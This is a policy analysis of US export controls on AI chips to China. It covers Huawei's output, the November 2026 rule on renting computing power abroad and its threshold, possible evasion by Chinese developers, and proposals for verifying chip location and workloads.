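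### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a protected market. Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia, at least officially, as the main source of AI computing power in China, because official exports stopped after the restriction on the H20. When Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips, they help pay for better ones, and their engineers learn to write software for Huawei's chips. The consultancy Futurum Group, in *Escape Velocity*, expects China to stop depending on foreign AI chips in 2027 or 2028.

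Supporters reply that Huawei can't make enough chips, or good enough ones, to replace Nvidia's. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, makes this case for keeping the controls. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 support him:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Its best chip does about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years old. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' chips to widen next year and thinks Huawei's will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

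Other export controls are largely responsible for Huawei's limited production of AI chips. The United States restricts sales to China of the machines that print the smallest circuits, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can. The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used TSMC silicon and South Korean memory, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei might produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028 would raise that figure to only about 11%.

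Futurum Group and Epoch AI disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Huawei could replace most of the chips China used to import without coming close to Nvidia's worldwide output. That would make China safer from American pressure but leave it with much less computing power than the United States. The gap in computing power matters more if the goal is to slow Chinese AI over the next few years, while China's reduced exposure to pressure matters more if the goal is to keep it dependent on American suppliers.

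Selling more chips also probably wouldn't reverse China's shift to domestic chips. China restricted the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume, and delayed the H200 for months. The controls may well have persuaded Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, but it was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before 2022. Now that Beijing decides which foreign chips come in, it can buy enough H200s to relieve the shortage and still reserve most of the market for Huawei. If the 879,000 chips BIS has approved were all H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026. A sale on that scale would help Chinese AI developers immediately and might do Huawei little harm.

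### Who bears the cost

American chip companies have lost a large market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the April 2025 restriction, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. But it can't make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere, so many of the chips it would have sold in China now go to other customers. Nvidia loses less when an H200 is blocked than when an H20 is, because it designed the H20 only for China.

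The controls also create work for other countries. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia set up a task force and promised tighter rules. It wants to become a hub for data centres, so it has to satisfy the United States without driving away Chinese investors. BIS depends on local help for checks like the one at Megaspeed, and a country that resents such requests could easily inspect fewer shipments.

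China can retaliate. It cut off exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need for products from cars to missiles. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had to allow Nvidia's sales again to restart those shipments. Once the government has traded one control for minerals, companies and allies may doubt how long the others will last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between continuing to bargain with China this way and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts something in between.

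### Misuse and speed

Export controls on chips do very little to stop an individual from misusing a model. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with an open model cost about $1,000 each, and an attacker could rent the chips by the hour. China has around two million H100-equivalents, more than enough for anyone who wants to do the same. A national shortage might raise the price of the attack by a few hundred dollars, but it would burden hospitals and universities much more, because they need chips for longer and have less money to spare.

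Chip controls also take a long time to work. If all sales to China stopped, the chips already there would keep running for years, and China would fall behind only gradually as other countries installed newer ones. Enforcement is slow too. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and prosecutors did not publicly connect it to smuggling until December 2026. In June, by contrast, the government cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide just by sending Anthropic an order.

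Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries over the internet. American rules generally allowed this when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, and the estimate doesn't count those chips.

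## Controls on renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. BIS now requires licences for large rentals. Like the bans on Claude accounts, the new rule depends on identifying the real customer, but it covers far fewer and much larger customers.

### How renting escaped the chip rules

Suppose a developer in Beijing rents several thousand B300 chips from a data centre in Malaysia. It sends its code and training data there over the internet, trains the model, and downloads the weights. The chips stay in Malaysia and only data crosses the border. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 13 hours. Downloading weights the size of Kimi K3's would take about 20 minutes.

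Export rules covered shipping the chips to Malaysia, but the data centre could then rent them to almost anyone. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Customers who rent a chip use it without receiving it, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy an H100 but not to rent one from a Malaysian company.

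Some Chinese companies turned to rented computing power early. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that iFlyTek used Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud services and other third parties. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over smuggling, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't get the chips shipped to them.

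### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was still pending that December, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) said the department might update it by the end of the year. The rules would have let the government see who was renting from American companies, but they would not have required an independent Malaysian cloud company to check its customers.

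The January 2025 rule on model weights, which BIS never enforced, could have made a cloud company liable for helping a customer export a controlled model without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask customers whether they intended to export the models they trained.

Congress has tried twice to give BIS clear authority over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version in January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate's version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November. Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such broad power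 over an international service. When the first version was before Congress, American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the bill would probably hold back AI development in the United States.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without the bill by controlling chips instead of rentals. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or transfer one abroad, if the exporter or transferor knows that it will go to a data centre that serves certain companies on a large scale. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows serves Moonshot.

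A licence is needed only if these companies get access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones. TPP is the measure of chip power that BIS uses in its other chip rules, and here the limit applies to the total across all chips. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. An operator therefore can't put 700 H100s in each of ten neighbouring buildings, run them as one system and count each building separately.

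Responsibility depends on who had "knowledge", which in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. The government can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. If Nvidia sells chips to a Norwegian data centre that has announced a large contract with Alibaba, Nvidia would struggle to claim it did not know. If the data centre has hidden the contract behind a Norwegian shell company, Nvidia may well have a defence. Under the rule, exporters and data centres are expected to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

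These duties continue after the sale. A data centre that buys chips to serve a German carmaker, then loses the contract and rents the chips to a Chinese developer, needs a licence for the change of use if the rental exceeds the threshold. This applies even to an owner who bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export. BIS normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

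Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. If BIS is slow to decide, a data centre could miss the deadline even if it applied promptly. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", which is a much more serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

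BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses to let Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad buy the same chips. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses videos for social media users or products for online shoppers.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips.

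The rule does not appear to cover chips inside the United States, since nobody exports them. A Chinese company might still be able to rent a large cluster in Virginia, though American officials could easily inspect it there. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the Remote Access Security Act as a way to bring some such rentals under export law.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

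A data centre can give Chinese companies the use of chips with a combined TPP of 12,000,000 before it needs a licence. That is about 758 H100s, with a TPP of about 15,830 each, or 222 B300s (about 28 servers), with a TPP of 54,000 each. At November's rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, 222 B300s would cost about $1.1 million a month, far more than most students, universities and small companies will ever spend.

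The amount of training that these chips could do is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 758 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double that total. The table uses the 16-bit figure and Epoch AI's estimates for R1, o1 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. The estimate for o1 is very uncertain.

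| | Operations | Time with 758 H100s | Blocks of 758 H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 2 |
| Level at which the EU presumes systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months | 5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 years | 18 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years | 215 |

A developer that stays under the threshold could repeat the computation behind R1, released in January 2025, in about five months. It could not train a model like Grok 4 in any useful time, and the best models of late 2026 have probably used even more computing power. The threshold therefore seems low enough to obstruct the training of a leading model at a single site.

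It still allows plenty of other work. A few hundred H100s are enough to train a specialised model, distil a larger one or test ideas for the next big training run. They are also far more than a cyberattack like Epoch AI's on Firefox needs.

BIS has considered larger quantities harmless before, though not for Chinese companies. Its abandoned 2025 rule would have let one buyer in most countries receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary licence.

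### Splitting the work

A developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting smaller clusters from several unconnected data centres. This works poorly for training one large model because the chips have to combine their results after every step, often several times a minute. A model with a trillion parameters has two terabytes of weights at 16 bits each, and sending that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. A developer can use faster connections, compress the data or combine results less often, but each option costs money or makes the training less efficient.

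Running 18 sites as one would also make them look like linked data centres. The legal position is less clear if the sites have different owners and only the tenant's software connects them. Each owner might see a customer that is below the threshold but sends an unusual amount of data elsewhere, and none would have a reason to add up the customer's total across the sites.

Splitting computing work across data centres is much easier when the sites don't have to work together, as when chatbots answer separate customers. If Moonshot needed 8,000 B300s to serve its customers, it could rent 222 in each of 37 data centres and direct each request to whichever was free. This might even be legal if the data centres had independent owners. Moonshot would have to negotiate 37 contracts and would probably pay more, but its customers would hardly notice. Developers can also spread out experiments and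 much of the trial and error in reinforcement learning this way.

Moonshot could also rent through nominal customers. For example, five companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same data centre, all secretly for Moonshot. If the companies are openly Chinese, Moonshot gains nothing, assuming that BIS adds together everything the data centre supplies to Chinese companies. There is some doubt that it does, because BIS's summary refers to access for "an entity". A company can raise the point in its comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

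If the five companies appear to be Singaporean, the data centre may believe it has no Chinese customers. But it could look for the similarities that providers use to link accounts, such as a shared bank account or the same engineers logging in to several clusters. Five new companies that each spend over a million dollars a month are also much easier to investigate than 25,000 API accounts.

### Moonshot's search for chips

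Moonshot has been the most visible company affected so far, but its chip shortage began well before the rule. It stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July because it couldn't meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). That month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, possibly for training (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

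By early November, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about renting 8,000 or more chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot wanted the chips mainly to serve customers, but was also interested in chips for training. If the chips were B300s, the deal would be 36 times the threshold. Renting in Europe instead of Asia would not avoid the rule, because BIS applies it to data centres in any foreign country.

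The clearest early effect was in Indonesia. Two people told The Information that, in the same week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's latest chips there (*China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At November's rental prices, that money would pay for about 2,400 B300s for a year or 800 for three years, both well over the threshold. The timing suggests that the rule stopped a rental within days, before BIS had punished anyone.

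Reuters reported on November 26 that Moonshot expected delays and was looking for computing capacity in Europe. The search began before the rule, so only the delays could be a result of it. Moonshot was also already short of chips, which could be another cause of the delays. Someone at Moonshot might also prefer to blame Washington for a late model, as with the reported delay at Z.ai.

Moonshot may also be able to rent chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes papers obtained by Bloomberg that show a deal for 32 B300 servers, which Moonshot disputes. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, just above the new threshold. But exporters already needed a licence to send those chips to China, so a rule about data centres abroad adds little. If renting abroad becomes harder, smuggled chips will be more valuable to Moonshot,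 though 256 chips would be a poor replacement for 8,000.

American cloud companies could also run Kimi K3 for their own customers. China Money Network reports that in August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking up to 30% of the revenue from such services. Moonshot would then earn money from K3 without having to find chips to serve those customers. BIS might have to decide whether a foreign data centre that shares revenue with Moonshot is supplying computing power "for" the company.

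The first three weeks could not have produced much more evidence than this. Data centres with existing Chinese customers had used less than a quarter of their 90 days, and a large training run can take months. A cancelled contract shows that one company took the rule seriously, but Moonshot could still find another data centre, get a licence or split its work. Better evidence will come from what happens to existing rentals after February 17 and whether Chinese developers release their next models later than planned.

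### Costs and objections

Supporters see the rule as overdue. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years. It makes little sense to stop a company in Beijing from buying 8,000 chips if it can rent the same chips in Malaysia. But renting left the United States with some control, because an operator can end a rental in a day, while a chip that has reached China is hard to recover. Large legal rentals also left contracts and payments that investigators could examine.

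The burden on data centres depends on the number and size of their customers. A data centre with ten large tenants can investigate each one thoroughly. A cloud company with 2,000 small customers may have to find out which are Chinese-owned, even though none comes near the threshold, because the Chinese-owned customers might together exceed it. It would also have to keep checking, since a customer can come under Chinese ownership after signing.

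Operators also worry about rentals they made before the rule. In the rule, BIS makes several claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. For years, operators could point to BIS's opinion that cloud computing was not an export. In guidance at the end of May 2026, BIS told "bona fide operators" that they could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that the guidance didn't define a bona fide operator. If BIS now punishes operators for rentals it had seemed to allow, other companies will have less reason to trust its guidance.

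Other governments may object that Washington is deciding whom their companies can serve. A Malaysian data centre that rents to a Chinese company under a Malaysian contract now has to ask BIS for permission. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia and Singapore can't easily refuse to cooperate while they depend on Nvidia, but the exemption for American companies will make it harder to persuade them that the rule is only about security.

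Data centres could avoid needing licences by buying chips that BIS doesn't control. A Malaysian operator with mostly Chinese tenants might prefer Huawei's chips to years of licence applications. Few operators have this choice now because Huawei makes so few chips and China wants most of them, but more could have it if production grows. BIS has tried to limit another alternative by giving chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show that a foundry can make their chips without a licence.

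Enforcement may depend on relations with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The week before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Because BIS will judge applications case by case, the administration could quietly approve large rentals during trade talks without changing the rule.

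### Tenants and account holders

A data centre is in a much better position to check a large tenant than a provider is to check an API account:

| | Data centre with a large tenant | Provider with an API account |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by a customer worth checking | At least $1.1 million a month for 222 B300s | About $110 a month for the average account in Alibaba's June campaign |
| Number of customers | Often dozens or hundreds | Often millions |
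| What it can usually see | Contract, payments, number of chips, network traffic | Payments, network addresses, text of requests and answers |
| What it usually can't see | The tenant's code and data | Who wrote a request |
| Replacing lost access | Weeks or months of negotiation | Possibly minutes, with a spare account |

A customer who makes 26 exchanges a day at 14 cents each pays about $110 a month, so a provider can't spend much on investigating them. A data centre could spend $50,000 on tracing a tenant's owners, visiting its offices and calling its bank, and that would be less than 5% of the first month's rent.

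However, a data centre has more reason than Anthropic to ignore suspicious customers. Anthropic loses almost nothing when it closes one suspicious account, but a data centre that loses its largest tenant may be unable to repay the loan it took out to buy the chips. The threat of losing access to new chips is meant to outweigh this financial incentive, but it will do so only if operators think that BIS is likely to find out.

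A single data centre may also involve several companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in guidance on its 2025 rule that one company may own the data centre, another the servers, and others may guard them or use the computing power. The data centre's owner might know only how much electricity a tenant uses, while the company that owns the servers knows the customer's name. BIS can ask each company for records, but a Chinese developer only has to deceive the one it rents from.

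Whether a tenant qualifies for the recommender-system exemption is harder to check than who owns it. A company like ByteDance could truthfully tell a data centre that it needs 5,000 chips to recommend videos, then use them at night to train a language model. The data centre would not know whether the rental needed a licence, even if it knew the tenant's name, parent company and address.

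## Checking where chips are and what they do

BIS can't watch every data centre abroad, and even a careful operator can't see what its tenants are computing. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want to get evidence from the chips themselves. A running chip can already help show roughly where it is, but getting evidence of what it is computing is much harder.

### Timing a chip's reply

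The most practical way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature, which confirms that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took. Each number is new, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

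Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and this one has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server, it is at most 1,000 kilometres from that server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every device on the route adds delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the area by combining measurements from several landmarks.

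The time a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location limits how far away the chip can be. A relay can easily disguise the chip's IP address, but it can't reduce the time the signal needs to travel. If a chip in Shenzhen replies to a server in Singapore through a relay in Singapore, the signal still has to cover about 2,600 kilometres each way, which takes at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but making it seem closer is much harder. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, concludes that this method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

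Location checks based on reply times can still be faked. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements, and that a fast private fibre link can make a chip seem closer than it is. The private link works if the regulator estimates distance from ordinary internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum. Relying only on the physical limit is safer but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. A strict limit would also have to allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip would show only that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark.

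The secret key is another weak point. If someone managed to copy it, a laptop in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

An honest owner's chip can also fail the check. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, but if a reply takes a roundabout route and arrives after 30 milliseconds, the check can only show that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes Shenzhen. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centres. Even then, accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

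Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the check's software would cost under $1 million to develop and its landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Spread over the 4.5 million AI chips that Nvidia sold in 2025, the yearly cost would be less than $3 per chip.

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is running and online, so the check can't track it in a crate or a warehouse. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. A missing response might then be the only sign that something is wrong, but chips also fail to respond when they are broken, in storage or waiting for a data center to open.

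The check also can't show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether its user is a local hospital or someone at Moonshot in Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection and also argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale. The first point is right, so location checks do very little to enforce the November limits on renting chips, though they can help enforce limits on shipping them.

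### Inspections, returns and registries

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET compared five ways of locating chips: visits, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and automatic methods such as GPS and timed replies. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only visits and timed replies were accurate, secure, repeatable and open to verification. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Feldgoise still recommends visits to follow up suspicious results, and concedes that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

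Inspectors need to do more than read labels, since smugglers can copy serial numbers onto dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald note that one of the Supermicro defendants also allegedly impersonated an assistant from the site's local law firm. They recommend testing whether the equipment works. A signed reply from a running chip would be even better, because smugglers couldn't fake it by copying a label.

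BIS could also ask owners to send chips in. Under this proposal, it would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A small sample can reveal a large diversion:

chance of picking a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of chips requested. If a company has secretly sold 20% of its chips, a request for ten has an 89% chance of including at least one that is missing. If it has sold 1%, the chance is only about 10%. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly, while the CSET researchers think mail-in inspections are not secure enough. Smugglers could send a different chip with the right serial number, so the embassy would need staff who could spot a fake. Checking the chip's secret key would presumably help too.

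All these methods work better if BIS has a registry of who owns each chip and where it should be. Otherwise, BIS wouldn't know that a chip in Jakarta was supposed to be in Oslo, or notice that a chip had never replied. The registry would have to record resales, which would require help from foreign sellers and governments. It would also show where much of the world's computing power is, which would make it a tempting target for spies.

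American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This is practical for a few suspicious shipments but not for millions of chips.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would make the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. The department would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to do this, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The House Rules Committee published an amendment, drafted that August, that would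 have allowed a year.

The bill calls only for technology that is "feasible and appropriate". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, the department could choose inspections, statements from companies or timed replies. A statement would offer little protection against a company willing to lie about where its chips were going.

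The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Banks's website, predicted that the Senate would add it to the annual defence bill. It was still a candidate for inclusion in mid-November, and lawmakers were still considering it at the end of the month.

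The industry disagrees about whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, notes that trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires it, but that nobody is likely to deploy it globally without such a law.

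In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional software service for monitoring chips, now called Fleet Intelligence. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was developing a location check for the service based on communication delays between chips and Nvidia's servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use the tool so that they can verify their chips' location for BIS audits.

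The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, though no outsider has checked that figure. This is a little over 2% of the number Nvidia sold in 2025 alone. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to a company that refuses. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a front company posing as some other kind of business might avoid it.

Older chips are also harder to check. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the necessary signed reports only on its Blackwell chips, such as the B300, and the newer Vera Rubin. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, so timing older chips may be possible, but many that have already been smuggled will probably never run the software.

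There is little other evidence from real-world use. Alphabet reportedly does something similar with the AI chips in its own data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). But Alphabet controls the buildings, the network and the chips, and it wants the check to succeed, whereas a smuggler would be trying to defeat it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could make chips easier for honest companies to get. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said he would gladly use the tool if it helped them get approval.

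### Finding out what a chip is computing

The simplest way to find out about a large training run is to make the developer report it. The European Union requires developers to notify the Commission when a model passes its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports show what law-abiding companies are doing, but a developer renting chips through a front company is unlikely to file one.

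Avellar and Grunewald also suggest audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. An auditor could compare contracts with the number of chips in the building and might notice that five small customers were really one large one. This would do more than a location check to enforce the rental rule, but it still would not show what the customer was doing with the chips.

Workload attestation is meant to show what chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally record a short fingerprint of the weights it is training. The developer would later give an inspector a record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector would rerun short parts of the training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. A developer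 that had secretly trained a different model would have to explain fingerprints that didn't match.

This would require changes to chips or their software, and developers would have to let inspectors work with their most valuable secrets. Existing signed reports do much less. Nvidia's service uses them to confirm the integrity of its chips, but not whether a customer is recommending videos or training a language model.

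Other proposals would make chips stop working unless they are licensed. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, describes a chip that does a limited amount of work under each licence and then needs a new one, signed with the regulator's key. If each licence covered 90 days of work, a smuggled chip would be useless within about three months of full use. The chip would be rather like an API account, which a provider can close at any time. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

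| Tool | What it can do | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Count the chips at a known site | Available |
| Trackers in shipments | Follow a suspicious crate | Available |
| Reports of large training runs | Show what honest developers are doing | Available, required in the EU |
| Timed replies | Limit how far away a running chip can be | In trial |
| Random return requests | Reveal large diversions | On paper |
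| Central chip registry | Show where each chip should be | On paper |
| Audits of cloud capacity | Show how much each customer rents | On paper |
| Workload attestation | Check what a chip has been training | On paper |
| Renewed permission | Stop an unlicensed chip from working | On paper |

### Security holes, shut-offs and foreign trust

Any new way of communicating with a chip could help an attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a flaw could affect American users and allies as well as smugglers. Supporters reply that the chips already send their makers data on temperature and power use, so a location check would add little risk. That is reasonable for a data centre that already sends this data, but a bank or military that deliberately keeps its chips off the internet would have to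 connect them.

Many critics also fear that the United States could use the system to turn off chips abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill requires no "kill switches". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the bill forbids features that would weaken security or disable a chip without due process. Nvidia has said of its software, "There is no kill switch," according to a CNBC report republished by Vietnam Star.

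These replies answer the objection to the current bill but not to Foster's next bill, because a licence to operate is useful only if a chip stops without it. An unlicensed chip in Shenzhen might stop as intended, but a hospital's chip might also stop because its owner missed a renewal or lost contact with the licensing server.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any, as The Decoder notes. Beijing also had a commercial motive, because it wanted companies to buy from Huawei. But a law requiring location checks would make China's warnings more believable to buyers in other countries. The loss of trust might cost American companies more in a few years, if Huawei has chips to spare by then.

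Publishing the software would let buyers confirm that it only answers location requests. It wouldn't tell them what a later update might do.

Permission systems would also concentrate a lot of power. If chips needed American licences to run, the US government could cut off any data centre that used them, including an ally's during a trade dispute, much as its June order cut off Fable 5. One remedy would be to divide the licensing key among, say, five governments, so that any three together could renew a licence. No single government could then switch off a country's chips, but the United States would have to give up some control over technology it sells, and there is no sign that it wants to.

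### Cheaper and more scattered training

All these tools rest on the assumption that an important AI model needs a lot of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms have already weakened this assumption, and that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, matching DeepSeek's R1 two years after its release would take an eighth of the original computation. The 758 H100s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence could do this in about 19 days, while the original computation would take them five months.

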